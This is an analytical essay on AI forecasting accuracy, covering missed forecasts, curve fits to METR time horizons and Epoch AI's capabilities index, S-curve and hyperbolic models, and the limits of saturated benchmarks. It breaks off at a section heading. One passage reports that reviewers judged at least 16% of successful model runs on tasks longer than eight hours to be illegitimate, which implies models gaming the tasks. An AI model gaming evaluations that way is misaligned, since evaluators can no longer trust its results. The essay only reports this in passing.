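The largest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences answered a survey about future milestones. According to Todd, their median date for AI solving a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Formal validation could take several years. Todd adds that by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

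LEAP's experts had more information but were not much more accurate. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that in August and September 2025, 277 of them gave a median chance of 10% that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium problem by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Todd's figure for the end of 2027 was 7%.

Many of the more sceptical panelists argued from the base rate, since mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. If solutions arrive at random at that rate, the chance of at least one more is 9% by the end of 2027, 19% by 2030 and 46% by 2040. The first two figures are almost exactly the panel's medians. This may be a coincidence, but the experts' near-term forecasts were about what one would have predicted in a world without AI. Some sceptics also pointed out that the prize rules require at least two years between publication and an award,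 which they thought nearly ruled out 2027 whatever the technology could do.

Todd says he was so far off because he had expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and problems that need a new idea.

### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, erred in the other direction, predicting faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo's headline estimate was that progress had run at 65% of the predicted pace, which they later raised to 75%. The estimate depends on how they combine the results. Averaging by category gave between 58% and 66%, while averaging over individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

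The clearest overshoot was on SWE-bench Verified. In the scenario, the best score rose from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but the actual best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation passed $500 billion in October 2025 instead of June, but its annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly more than the scenario's $18 billion. Progress on the 80% time horizon was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the team's forecasting model, but only 0.66 times as fast as on the curve the team had published, which contained an error.

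Actual revenue has since overtaken the scenario. It gave the largest AI company $38 billion of annualised revenue in September 2026, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion. Todd also points out that *AI 2027* described what its writers thought was the single most likely course of events, which came earlier than their median forecast, so events that run slower than the scenario are not necessarily slower than its writers expected.

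Todd thinks company leaders were also too optimistic, but only a little, since what they promised within six months usually took six to 18 months. But in December 2024 Elon Musk thought it increasingly likely that AI would surpass the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025, which did not happen.

Forecasters who expected fast progress were wrong by less than the median LEAP expert. At 75% of the pace they expected, something they forecast to arrive in 12 months takes 16. The median LEAP expert expected models to reach a FrontierMath score in 2030 that models passed in 2026.

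### Old trends, curved lines and percentages

Todd attributes some of his forecasting error to averaging two trends. In early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster progress that had begun in 2024 would last, and his numbers often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Averaging the growth rates for doubling every 7 months and every 3.6 months gives one doubling every 4.8 months. If the faster trend continues for a year, that forecast ends up too low by a factor of about 1.75. Averaging was a defensible response to the uncertainty, and Todd says he had stopped doing it by the end of 2025.

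LEAP's time-horizon forecasts don't fit this explanation, because they contain no trace of the new trend. Going from 1.5 hours to 3.4 between 20 April and the end of December requires a doubling time of about seven months, the rate for 2019 to early 2025. METR's January estimate of 131 days would have given 5.8 hours, and its estimate of 89 days for models since 2024 would have given nearly 11. (METR calculates these rates for the 50% time horizon; the comparison assumes that the 80% version grows equally fast.)

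People also underestimate exponential growth. In *Misperception of exponential growth*, Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975) asked people to guess how exponentially growing number series and graphs would continue. Often two thirds of the guesses were below a tenth of the correct value. Steeper series produced larger errors, and neither an explanation of exponential growth nor everyday experience of it helped. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) found in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* that Americans tended to picture infections as rising in a straight line. In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, Schonger and Sele (2020) reduced the error by describing growth in doubling times instead of percentages. The error disappeared when they asked how much time a measure would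 gain instead of how many cases it would prevent.

LEAP's spring survey offers a test of whether professional forecasters make this mistake, because panelists also gave a date for the first 80% time horizon of 8 hours. The superforecasters' median was 2028. Their forecast for December 2026 implies a gain of 2 hours in a little over eight months, and a straight line at that rate reaches 8 hours in July 2028. Even the old seven-month doubling time gets there in September 2027. The experts' median was 2030, which is slower than a straight line. A group that followed the old trend would have given earlier dates, though some panelists may have expected a real slowdown, and the medians of two questions need not describe any one person's view.

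The 2025 survey fits this explanation less well. In their written reasons, many participants multiplied revenue by two or three for each year instead of adding a fixed amount. They also expected public concern to grow far faster than it did. If they intuitively underestimated all growth, that forecast would have been too low.

Todd's other confession is about percentages. He hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is about as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. This follows from the S-shaped curve behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. If p is the score, a steady gain in capability multiplies the odds by the same factor each time:

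odds = p ÷ (1 − p)

When the odds double at each step, a score that starts at 2% goes to 4%, 8%, 14%, 25%, 40%, 57%, 72%, 84% and 91%. Forecasts that add the same number of points every year will therefore be too low near the bottom, roughly right in the middle, and too high near the top.

LiveCodeBench Pro started near the bottom. The experts' median forecast rose from 7% (one problem in 15) to 14% in a year and 33% in 2030, a gain of 7 points in the first year and about 5 in each later year. Had the forecast odds kept growing at their first-year rate, they would have implied a score of about 80% in 2030. SWE-bench Verified started near the top, at 72%, and there both the survey and *AI 2027* were too high. This is the only explanation that predicts misses in both directions, but two benchmarks are a weak test, and some of the survey's participants had other reasons for their forecasts.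 They expected companies to train models specifically for SWE-bench, and they knew that benchmarks often saturate quickly.

In the middle of the curve, extrapolating percentages and extrapolating odds give similar forecasts. FrontierMath scores rose from about 19% in Epoch AI's own test of o3 to 40.7% a year later. Adding another 22 points gives 63% for the end of 2026, and extending the odds gives 67%. Both forecasts are well below the 94% actually reached.

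### Old numbers and unseen models

Every participant in the 2025 survey saw the outdated revenue baseline that Cotra had used. By Epoch AI's figures, the median forecast was too low by a factor of 1.9. The baseline accounted for a factor of 1.36, and the remaining factor of 1.40 came from expecting revenue to grow 3.4-fold when it grew about 4.8-fold. A correct baseline would therefore have removed nearly half of the error on a logarithmic scale. Underestimating growth was an ordinary mistake, since few businesses of that size have ever grown nearly fivefold in a year.

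Superforecasters underestimated revenue again the following year. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July. Todd may have overcorrected with a median forecast of $225 billion.

Models that forecasters have not yet seen have much the same effect as old numbers. In the LEAP time-horizon survey, the starting level of 1.5 hours was out of date within three weeks. At the old seven-month doubling time, Mythos's 3.1 hours in early May would grow to 6.7 hours by the end of December, close to Todd's 6 hours. Including Mythos would have doubled a forecast, even one that ignored the faster trend completely. The relative success of company leaders fits this explanation, since they see models before anyone else does.

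News about an unreleased model can also mislead forecasters. After OpenAI announced o3, one Epoch AI researcher thought 75% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025 was a reasonable forecast, but later decided he had given too much weight to a single jump. OpenAI's reported score for o3 was also several points higher than the score Epoch AI measured.

The Cybench forecasts were wrong for a different reason. Many participants expected companies to keep quiet about high hacking scores to avoid scrutiny, so they lowered their forecasts.

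### Bias, or a few shared surprises?

Twenty forecasts that all turn out too low look like strong evidence of bias. They are weaker evidence than they look if one event made all of them wrong. When n forecast errors have an average correlation of ρ with each other, they carry about as much information as this many independent ones:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Twenty forecasts whose errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5 provide about as much evidence as two independent forecasts. The correlation between AI benchmarks is probably high, because a single capability score per model explains most of the results on dozens of tests.

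If the four AI outcomes in the 2022 tournament had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a joint chance of 3 in 100,000, which would be strong evidence against their forecasts. But if one development drove all four, the joint chance could be as high as 2.3%, the probability they gave the least likely outcome. Careful forecasters are sometimes that unlucky. The arrival of reasoning models in 2024, which hardly anyone was considering in 2022, is an obvious candidate for part of that shared cause.

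Forecasts in Steinhardt's two contests, the 2022 tournament and LEAP's forecasts for 2026 all underestimated benchmark results. This pattern does not settle whether forecasts are biased, either. Four independent, unbiased contests would all miss in the same direction one time in eight, and these four were not fully independent because some of their periods overlapped.

Older forecasts show a narrower kind of bias. Open Philanthropy (2023), a grant-maker, checked where the true answers to 69 questions fell within the ranges of AI forecasts it had commissioned on the prediction site Metaculus. The forecasts showed no bias overall, but they were too low for benchmark scores and too high for computing power and the number of research papers. An earlier survey of 352 AI scientists also had a mixed record across its 32 milestones, and the magazine Asterisk, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, judged the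 overall result "just right".

A better test of bias is whether someone with the information available at the time could have predicted which way a forecast would miss. The 2022 forecasters mostly pass this test, because they had little data on language models and no trend in time horizons to consult. The revenue forecast for 2025 does worse, since anyone who looked for a more recent figure would have raised it. LEAP's time-horizon medians of spring 2026 do worst. METR had published its faster trends three months earlier and Mythos already existed, and both were reasons to forecast longer horizons. That error looks like slow updating, which is a form of bias even if it began with a genuine surprise in 2024.

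Raising every forecast by a standard amount would still be a mistake. A forecaster who did that at the start of 2025 would have been further off on SWE-bench Verified, public concern, and most of the numbers in *AI 2027*.

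## Can the data show whether progress is accelerating or levelling off?

METR's time horizons and the Epoch Capabilities Index both began growing faster in about 2024, but forecasters disagree about what kind of change that was. Progress may have sped up once and stayed at the new rate, it may still be accelerating, or it may be in the steep middle of a curve that will soon flatten. The data so far would look much the same in all three cases, but the forecasts for next year would be very different.

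### Eight curves and four measures

The most systematic test is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April. It covers the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another built from WeirdML V2, a test in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems. All four scales behave like logarithms, so a straight line means steady exponential growth. The researchers fitted eight curves to each, where y is the score and t is time:

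| Curve | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt | Constant speed |
| Reasoning split | two separate straight lines | One line for reasoning models, one for the rest |
| Broken line | straight, with at most one bend | One change of speed, on whatever date fits best |
| Log-augmented | a + t(b + c ln t) | Speeds up, but more and more gently |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Speed rises by the same amount each year |
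| Power law | a + b(t + t0)^p | Speeds up at a rate set by p |
| Exponential | a + b·e^(ct) | Speed itself grows exponentially |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t0 − t) | Reaches infinity at t0 |

A curve with more adjustable parameters will usually fit past data better, so Epoch AI judged each curve by how well it predicted later data. For its capabilities index, the researchers first fitted the curves to models released up to June 2024 and measured the errors on later models. They then added the next model, refitted the curves, and repeated this to the end of the data. They recorded errors for the next release and for all releases within 3, 6, 9 and 12 months, having decided beforehand to use the six-month window as the main test. To test the ranking, they also dropped observations and checked whether a different curve ranked first.

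Splitting the models into reasoning and non-reasoning groups gave the best predictions overall on three of the four measures. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. At that pace, a time horizon that had been doubling every seven months would double every 2.3 to 3.5 months.

WeirdML was the exception, and a single straight line predicted its results best. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that companies have not trained their models for such conditions. But WeirdML had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed a real change of speed. The three measures that did speed up focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so companies can train models by rewarding correct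 ones. Progress in other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

The winning curve also benefits from hindsight. OpenAI released the first reasoning model in September 2024, so nobody could have drawn a separate line for such models in June of that year. Testing on later data guards against fitting a curve too closely to earlier data, but it doesn't correct for choosing the type of curve after seeing what happened. None of the eight curves flattens towards a ceiling, so the study compares constant speed with various kinds of acceleration and provides little evidence about levelling off.

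### Nearly equal fits, very different years

For each single measure, several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well as the split. To see why this is a problem, suppose a time horizon doubled every 7 months for 20 months, then every 3.6 months for another 20, and now stands at 10 hours. The table extends three curves fitted on a logarithmic scale to those 40 months.

| Curve | Today | In 6 months | In 12 months | In 24 months |
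|---|---|---|---|---|
| One straight line | 6 hours | 15 | 36 | 210 |
| Two straight lines | 10 hours | 32 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Quadratic | 11 hours | 49 | 250 | 11,000 |

During the 40 months of data, the two-line and quadratic curves never differ by more than 19%, which is small compared with METR's interval for a single recent model, which can span a factor of more than ten. The curves differ by a factor of 1.6 six months ahead, 2.5 a year ahead, and more than ten two years ahead. Epoch AI's main test uses a lead time of six months, so it favours curves that are accurate over that period and is much less useful for forecasting a year ahead.

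*(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* reached a similar result using a statistical model designed for exams, which allows two tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty. A straight line, a quadratic, a power law and a curve with a ceiling all fitted METR's data about equally well. The straight line gave a one-month time horizon in September 2028, and the quadratic gave one in November 2027. The curve with a ceiling almost never reached one month. With a hyperbolic curve, the estimated date at which the time horizon becomes infinite hardly moved from the initial assumption, so the data contained no information about it.

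Small corrections to the newest results also matter more than they seem to, because they can change how much the curve bends. In March, METR (2026) reported that fixing the modelling bug behind its first figure for Claude Opus 4.6 lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20% and changed older models' horizons less.

Whether a curve bends also depends on the scale. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that claims of exponential progress or of a plateau need a scale on which one extra unit always means the same improvement, and that AI capability has no such scale. Rescaling the vertical axis can straighten a gentle curve, but it can't easily explain a sudden change of slope, especially one that appears at about the same date on several measures that were built differently. The evidence for a break in 2024 is therefore stronger than the evidence for continuing acceleration since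 then.

The answer also depends on how success is defined. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* finds little support so far for superexponential growth on METR's measure, which requires the same success rate from models at every task length. It finds stronger support when models are compared with people, who also fail more often on long tasks.

More elaborate statistical methods would not make up for the shortage of data. In *Jolting Technologies*, Orban (2025) built a detector for growth whose acceleration is itself increasing, but tested it only on simulated series because suitable real ones were lacking. In the noisiest simulations, the detector missed 15% of the series with such growth and raised a false alarm in 15% of the others.

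### Curves that run to infinity

The timeline model behind *AI 2027* gave roughly 40% probability to superexponential growth in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), a computational physicist writing as titotal objected that the team had assumed this curve rather than found it in the data. The model started with an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes and a first doubling time of 4.5 months. Under this curve, the time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting level. When a reader changed the 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the model's most likely date for a superhuman coder (an AI that does the work of an AI researcher 30 times as fast and as cheaply) was still the middle of 2026, although the median moved to 2035.

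titotal then fitted a curve of the same family to METR's data, next to a gentler accelerating curve with the same number of adjustable parameters. The two fits were almost indistinguishable. By 2030 the first was infinite and the second had reached a time horizon of a few months.

The *AI 2027* team gave several reasons for its choice. One was that long tasks might need few new skills, so going from a week to a year could be half as hard as going from an hour to a week. titotal doubted this, because models learn from examples and there are far more tutorials for short jobs than for year-long projects. Another reason was that companies had begun releasing models sooner after finishing them. This counts against the choice, because if GPT-4 was ready months before its release, the real gap between it and later models was longer than the release dates suggest, and progress was slower.

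The team agreed to drop the argument about release dates, promised to correct other mistakes, and awarded titotal a $500 bounty. They also accepted that their choice of superexponential curve was fairly arbitrary, but they stood by the forecast. They argued that leaving out every factor that lacks data would make a forecast worse. They also argued that the case for shrinking doubling times is strongest for very long tasks, since going from 100 years to 1,000 is probably easier than going from one day to ten. Even without assuming that doubling times shrink, they gave superhuman coders more than a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. This is a reasonable defence of using judgement, but in making it the team conceded that METR's data gave their particular curve no special support.

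Later measurements haven't settled the dispute. The best 80% time horizon rose from 15 minutes in February 2025 to 3.1 hours with Anthropic's Mythos, released in April 2026. Counting from February 2025, the *AI 2027* formula gives 2.6 hours for April 2026, and a constant doubling time of 3.7 months gives 3.1 hours. One AI model's result isn't enough to tell which is right. The data do rule out the fastest of the six curves that titotal drew to show how many different trajectories fit the 2025 evidence. Two of the six, including the *AI 2027* curve with the team's assumed research speed-ups added, had AI managing six-week tasks at 80% reliability by mid-2026.

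The best-known curve of this kind describes world population. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*, fitted a hyperbola to population estimates covering about two thousand years:

population = 179 billion ÷ (2026.87 − year)^0.99

They also offered an explanation for the fit. People cooperate and develop technology that keeps more people alive, so a larger population grows faster. The table compares their formula with the United Nations' later population estimates, in billions.

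| Year | Formula | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |

For 40 years the formula stayed within about 13% of the actual population, which in 1975 was above the formula's figure. But the growth rate had peaked in the 1960s, as families in more and more countries began having fewer children. By 1990 the formula implied growth of 2.7% a year and the actual rate was below 2%, although the population was still slightly above the formula's figure. The formula predicted an infinite population in November 2026, when about 8.3 billion people were alive.

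Someone who only checked whether population was on the curve would have noticed the failure about 30 years late. The same could happen with time horizons, because a curve's close fit to the latest model is only weak evidence that doubling times are still shrinking. Comparing growth rates gives an earlier warning, but a reliable estimate of a growth rate requires data from several models.

### The case for an S-curve

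Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue for the opposite ending. They took the 15 models that had set records on METR's measure, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and fitted an S-shaped curve to their time horizons:

h = γ · σ(δ1·d + δ2)

Here d is a model's release date and γ is the ceiling. Growth on such a curve is fastest at the turning point, halfway to the ceiling, and then slows. The best fit put the turning point on 6 June 2025, eight months before the preprint appeared. METR had also considered an S-curve, but found a turning point far in the future.

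The S-curve fit the 15 time horizons much more closely than METR's exponential did. Its mean squared error was 27, against 340 for the exponential, which correspond to typical misses of about 5 and 18 minutes. Much of that advantage comes from how the errors were measured. Ge and colleagues minimised errors in minutes, so a ten-minute miss in 2025 counted heavily, while GPT-2's horizon of a few seconds hardly affected the fit. METR minimised errors on a logarithmic scale, where being wrong by a factor of two counts equally in any year. Plotted in minutes, the time horizons of models from September 2024 onwards lie close to a straight line, as does the middle of an S-curve. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the different error measures make the comparison unfair, and that they tested their curves only on the data used to fit them.

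They also give a reason to expect a plateau. In a second model, a time horizon is the product of two technologies, each with its own S-curve:

h = γ1 · base · (1 + γ2 · reasoning)

The base part covers gains from larger models and more data, and the reasoning part applies only to models trained to reason. In this account, the base part had begun to level off by late 2024 because further scaling had become so expensive, but reasoning arrived at the same time and kept overall growth going. The fitted turning points are 21 November 2024 for the base part and 6 June 2026 for the reasoning part. Extending METR's exponential therefore assumes that new breakthroughs will keep arriving, which is not guaranteed.

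Ge and colleagues also prove that a product of many S-curves, with turning points spread evenly over time, grows exponentially at first and eventually levels off. The growth rate of such a product is the sum of its parts' growth rates, and an S-curve's growth rate always falls. A fixed set of technologies can therefore produce a gradual slowdown but not the speed-up of 2024. The fitted model can produce a speed-up only because reasoning switches on partway through, and a similar event could happen again.

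Their paper does not state the simple curve's ceiling, but one can work out an upper limit. In June 2025 the curve must have been below about 2.3 hours, the time horizon of GPT-5 that August, so its ceiling, which is twice its June value, is below about 4.6 hours. METR measured Claude Opus 4.5 above that, at 4 hours 49 minutes. It added the model to its results page on 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the preprint's date, but Ge and colleagues' list stops one model earlier. That measurement alone was too uncertain to refute the curve. The measurement of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 did refute it, since even the bottom of its confidence interval was 5.3 hours.

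The two-part model's forecasts held up a little longer, staying close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026, when the old seven-month trend would have reached roughly five hours. After its turning point, each part can at most double, which caps the time horizon at about 20 hours. The 27 hours that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November exceed that cap, although they come from different tasks, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that reviewers judged at least 16% of the successful runs on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate. Still, time horizons kept growing when, on both S-curves, they should have been slowing down. The conference version, *Position*, has the firmer subtitle *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, which the later measurements do not support.

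Progress could still level off later, but an S-curve fitted today would be no better at predicting when. The early part of an S-curve is almost exactly exponential, so small differences in the data can produce wildly different estimates of the ceiling, as METR points out. In 2025, titotal fitted an S-curve to scores on the machine-learning benchmark RE-Bench, leaving the ceiling free, and the fit put the scores already near their maximum. titotal did not believe this result, and the best score nearly doubled that year.

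Epidemics, whose mechanism scientists understand far better, present the same difficulty. In *The turning point and end of an expanding epidemic cannot be precisely forecast*, Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) fitted a standard infection model with an added term for lockdown to Spain's Covid-19 cases. While cases were still rising, the data were compatible both with an approaching peak and with continued exponential growth. Even a slowdown in new infections was not enough to date the peak. The problem remained with error-free simulated data, because tiny differences in the parameters grow exponentially. They concluded that, beyond a short period, forecasters could give only probabilities for different outcomes.

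AI forecasters have less data than epidemic forecasters. Spain reported cases every day, whereas METR's series contained 15 record-setting models in nearly seven years. An epidemic also has a known limit, because it eventually runs out of people to infect, but nobody knows what the equivalent limit for time horizons would be.

### What one big jump can mean

Since curve fitting can't identify the long-run shape, forecasters also look for causes. When Mythos appeared in April 2026, it represented about six months of progress in two on Anthropic's internal version of the capabilities index. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, gave four possible explanations. Each one implies something different about the months that follow:

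| Explanation | What should happen next |
|---|---|
| Luck, or Anthropic catching up with rivals | The next models return to the old trend |
| An unusually large, one-off increase in training compute | Progress pauses until the old trend catches up, after about four months |
| Models learning general skills for long, independent tasks | Faster growth continues on those tasks, but not necessarily in mathematics or exams |
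| AI making the researchers much faster | Growth speeds up on most measures, and each gain helps to produce the next |

Todd found the first two most plausible. Anthropic had been behind on the capabilities index, and Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests a much larger model. He doubted the fourth because AI had not yet made researchers productive enough to account for such a jump. A reader objected to the third, arguing that getting good at jobs lasting several weeks does not make a junior programmer able to lead a project lasting years.

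Outside estimates put Mythos roughly on trend on Epoch AI's index, but they were converted from Anthropic's own scores, as another reader pointed out. They are therefore not independent evidence that the improvement might be limited to coding and long tasks.

Todd's first indicator was the model's 80% time horizon. Anthropic's index implied about 6 hours, and METR measured 3.1. That was half the jump he was watching for, but twice the previous record. He also asked whether Anthropic's revenue would keep growing tenfold a year. It did, rising from at most about $10 billion at the end of 2025 to around $65 billion by September.

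A temporary boost could last longer than one model. *METR Time Horizons*, written after METR's January update, attributed growth of about tenfold a year to companies rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts. It expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once this training took up a sizable share of computing budgets. METR's November doubling time of 3.6 months still amounts to tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown had not arrived by then. That figure also shows little sign of the further acceleration that the fourth explanation implies. However, METR's study of Anthropic found that the company's recent progress was about twice as fast as before, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

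Data from inside the companies suggest slower progress than benchmarks do. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons inferred from the capabilities index with figures on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. At 80% reliability, the inferred time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant gap would be compatible with any growth rate, since real work may be harder than test tasks by a fixed factor. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolating METR's trend implies. Four months is a short period, and his benchmark figures are estimates, not METR measurements. But if the gap keeps widening through 2027, benchmark trends will overstate the acceleration in useful work even if every benchmark score is correct.

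## Can progress still be measured once models outgrow the tests?

A forecast that extends a trend has to start from the ability of today's best model. When that model solves nearly every task in a test, the test is saturated, and forecasters lose this starting point because the results show that the model's ability is above some level, but not how far above.

METR ran into this problem in early 2026. When it enlarged its test in January, METR (2026) reported that the upper end of the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 had fallen from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. It then estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper end was 5.5 times the central estimate, so with one new model METR lost more precision than it had gained from the extra tasks.

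Few of the tasks were long enough to help measure models at this level, and METR had timed humans on only five of the tasks longer than eight hours.

### Why the interval widens

The curve that METR fitted to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results comes close to a simple rule, in which the odds of success equal the time horizon h divided by the length of the task t:

p ÷ (1 − p) = h ÷ t

The table applies this rule to an invented test of 19 unrelated tasks, each 16 hours long.

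| True time horizon | Chance of solving each task | Tasks solved on average | Typical variation from luck | Extra tasks solved if the time horizon doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 50% | 9.5 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| 32 hours | 67% | 12.7 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| 64 hours | 80% | 15.2 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 128 hours | 89% | 16.9 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 256 hours | 94% | 17.9 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

When a model's time horizon is 16 hours, doubling it adds more solved tasks than luck usually adds or takes away. At 64 hours the two effects are equal, and beyond that luck matters more. A model with a time horizon of 128 hours would solve all 19 tasks about one time in nine, so a perfect score could mean a time horizon of roughly 128 hours or anything longer. METR's real test also has shorter tasks, which help a little. But its tasks come from only about 80 families of similar tasks, as METR explains, so a model that has learned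 one trick may solve several of them.

Cotra considers the widening interval around time horizon estimates a strength of the measure. The interval around a percentage score narrows as the score nears 100%, so a saturated benchmark looks most precise when it is no longer informative. A time horizon has no upper limit, and its interval can widen as evidence becomes scarcer.

Another weakness of the 80% time horizon is that it can fall because a model got better at tasks it usually fails. The cause is that METR fits a single two-parameter curve to each model's results and reads both the 50% and the 80% figure from it. METR (2026) acknowledged this problem in a January note on the measure's limitations.

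### Longer tasks and tasks that need judgement

The obvious remedy is to add longer tasks, but people have to do them first. METR typically has about four people attempt each task, so twenty 40-hour tasks would need 3,200 hours of skilled work, even if nobody failed. According to a reply in the discussion of *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, METR's earlier timings, which are still incomplete, took several researcher-years. Elapsed time is an even harder limit than money, because someone has to spend a year on a task to show that it takes that long, and at the latest growth rate time horizons would grow tenfold in that year.

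In April 2026, Lee warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the most famous chart in AI might soon be obsolete. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR added Claude Mythos, the last model in the original series, in May.

The November update by Kinniment and colleagues moved to tasks that take people much longer. The time horizons of up to 27 hours come from tasks with checkable answers. On the coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested. Once models reach that level, the time a person needs is a poor guide to how much better the next model is.

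The update also included tasks that a program can't grade. Models designed new evaluations of AI systems, which METR's researchers scored, and separately rated philosophical arguments. According to Newsroom America, which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at rating the arguments. But newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Presumably a design can pass the bar without METR's staff finding it useful.

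Ratings like these rank models, but nobody can calculate a doubling time from a step between "clearly below" and "borderline above". METR's Matt Putz expects trends on work rated this way to remain difficult to establish. The precise figures therefore cover tasks where a computer can reward correct answers, which are the tasks companies can most easily train models to do. Choosing a new research direction, which matters more for automating research, has no comparable trend line.

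### What errors in the human timings would change

Even for tasks with checkable answers, the human completion times are uncertain, but METR's analysis treats them as exact. When ErnestScribbler allowed for failed attempts, averages based on only a few people, and tasks that nobody had completed, the intervals around the time horizons became 14% wider and doubling times changed by less than 10%. A systematic timing error could shift every time horizon by a factor of 2.3 but would not change the slope of the trend line.

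An error of a factor of 2.3 means that METR's latest result of 27 hours could really be 12 or 62 hours, and it shifts the predicted date of reaching any given time horizon by 4.3 months at the current rate. A 10% error in the doubling time makes a one-year forecast wrong by a factor of at most 1.3, and the forecast error takes more than three years to reach 2.3. (The choice of tasks and starting year can change the doubling time by much more than 10%.) It is therefore safer to forecast that the best time horizon will grow tenfold in a year on the same tasks than that it will reach 270 hours, because timing errors that affect all tasks equally cancel out when only growth is forecast.

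Timing errors that grow with task length would distort the doubling time. METR may have timed stronger people on harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler could not test this without more of METR's data. If the timings for one-hour tasks are right but the people who did the 27-hour tasks were 1.5 times as fast as a typical professional, those longer tasks would take a typical professional about 40 hours. The rise over the twenty months to November 2026 would then be from one hour to about 40 instead of 27, and the doubling time for that period would be 3.7 months instead of 4.2.

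Differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length also mostly affect the level of measured time horizons. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that METR's 80% time horizons are off by an order of magnitude, because unusually hard tasks lower a model's time horizon more than unusually easy ones raise it. Correcting this moves the forecast dates by only about a year, because at the paper's estimated doubling time of 4.3 months, time horizons grow tenfold in about 14 months.

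### When a long task is many short ones

Accurate timings would not help if the time people need for a task stopped reflecting its difficulty. Cotra thinks this could happen once tasks are long enough to split into shorter ones. Writing a simple browser game takes about a day and is hard to split up, because the rules, graphics and controls all depend on one another. Most far longer projects can be split up, and few are like a mathematician's year of work on one conjecture, which one person has to think through alone.

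The statistical model that Nguyen and Fithian fitted to METR's data makes the argument more precise:

log-odds of success = a − b · f(log t)

Here a is the model's ability, b is a constant, and f(log t) is the difficulty for AI of a task that takes a person time t. At the time horizon h the log-odds are zero, so f(log h) = a/b. If f rises steadily, equal gains in ability multiply the time horizon by equal factors. Between 2 and 30 minutes f is nearly flat, so a small gain in ability moves the time horizon from one end of that range to the other. Cotra's argument implies that there may be another flat stretch among very long tasks, perhaps beyond 80 hours. As METR adds longer tasks, it could check this by plotting estimated difficulty against human time, which Nguyen and Fithian recommend.

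Dividing a project is only useful if someone can check the pieces. Suppose a 1,000-hour project splits into 50 pieces of 20 hours, and an AI gets each piece right half the time. If nobody can tell which pieces are wrong, the chance that all 50 are right is less than one in a thousand trillion. If a test catches every faulty piece, the AI can redo those pieces and finish the project in about 100 attempts on average, two per piece. By March 2026, AI agents had already written a web browser and a C compiler. The results were imperfect, but each job would take one person weeks or months. Cotra thought the agents' time horizon on such precisely specified work was already above 100 hours. Work that depends on judgement is much harder to check piece by piece.

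Her colleague Tom Cunningham proposed measuring tasks by how long a large team would need to finish them. This made almost no difference on METR's tasks in early 2026, which went up to about 20 hours. But the invented 1,000-hour project would count as 20 hours plus the time needed to plan it and join the pieces.

If time horizons rose suddenly for this reason, a software company would still get its month-long projects done. But it would be a mistake to infer that models had become equally good at problems that can't be divided. METR's November results show no such jump, although 27 hours is well short of the 80 hours at which Cotra thought the effect might appear.

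### Whether "accelerating" depends on the scale

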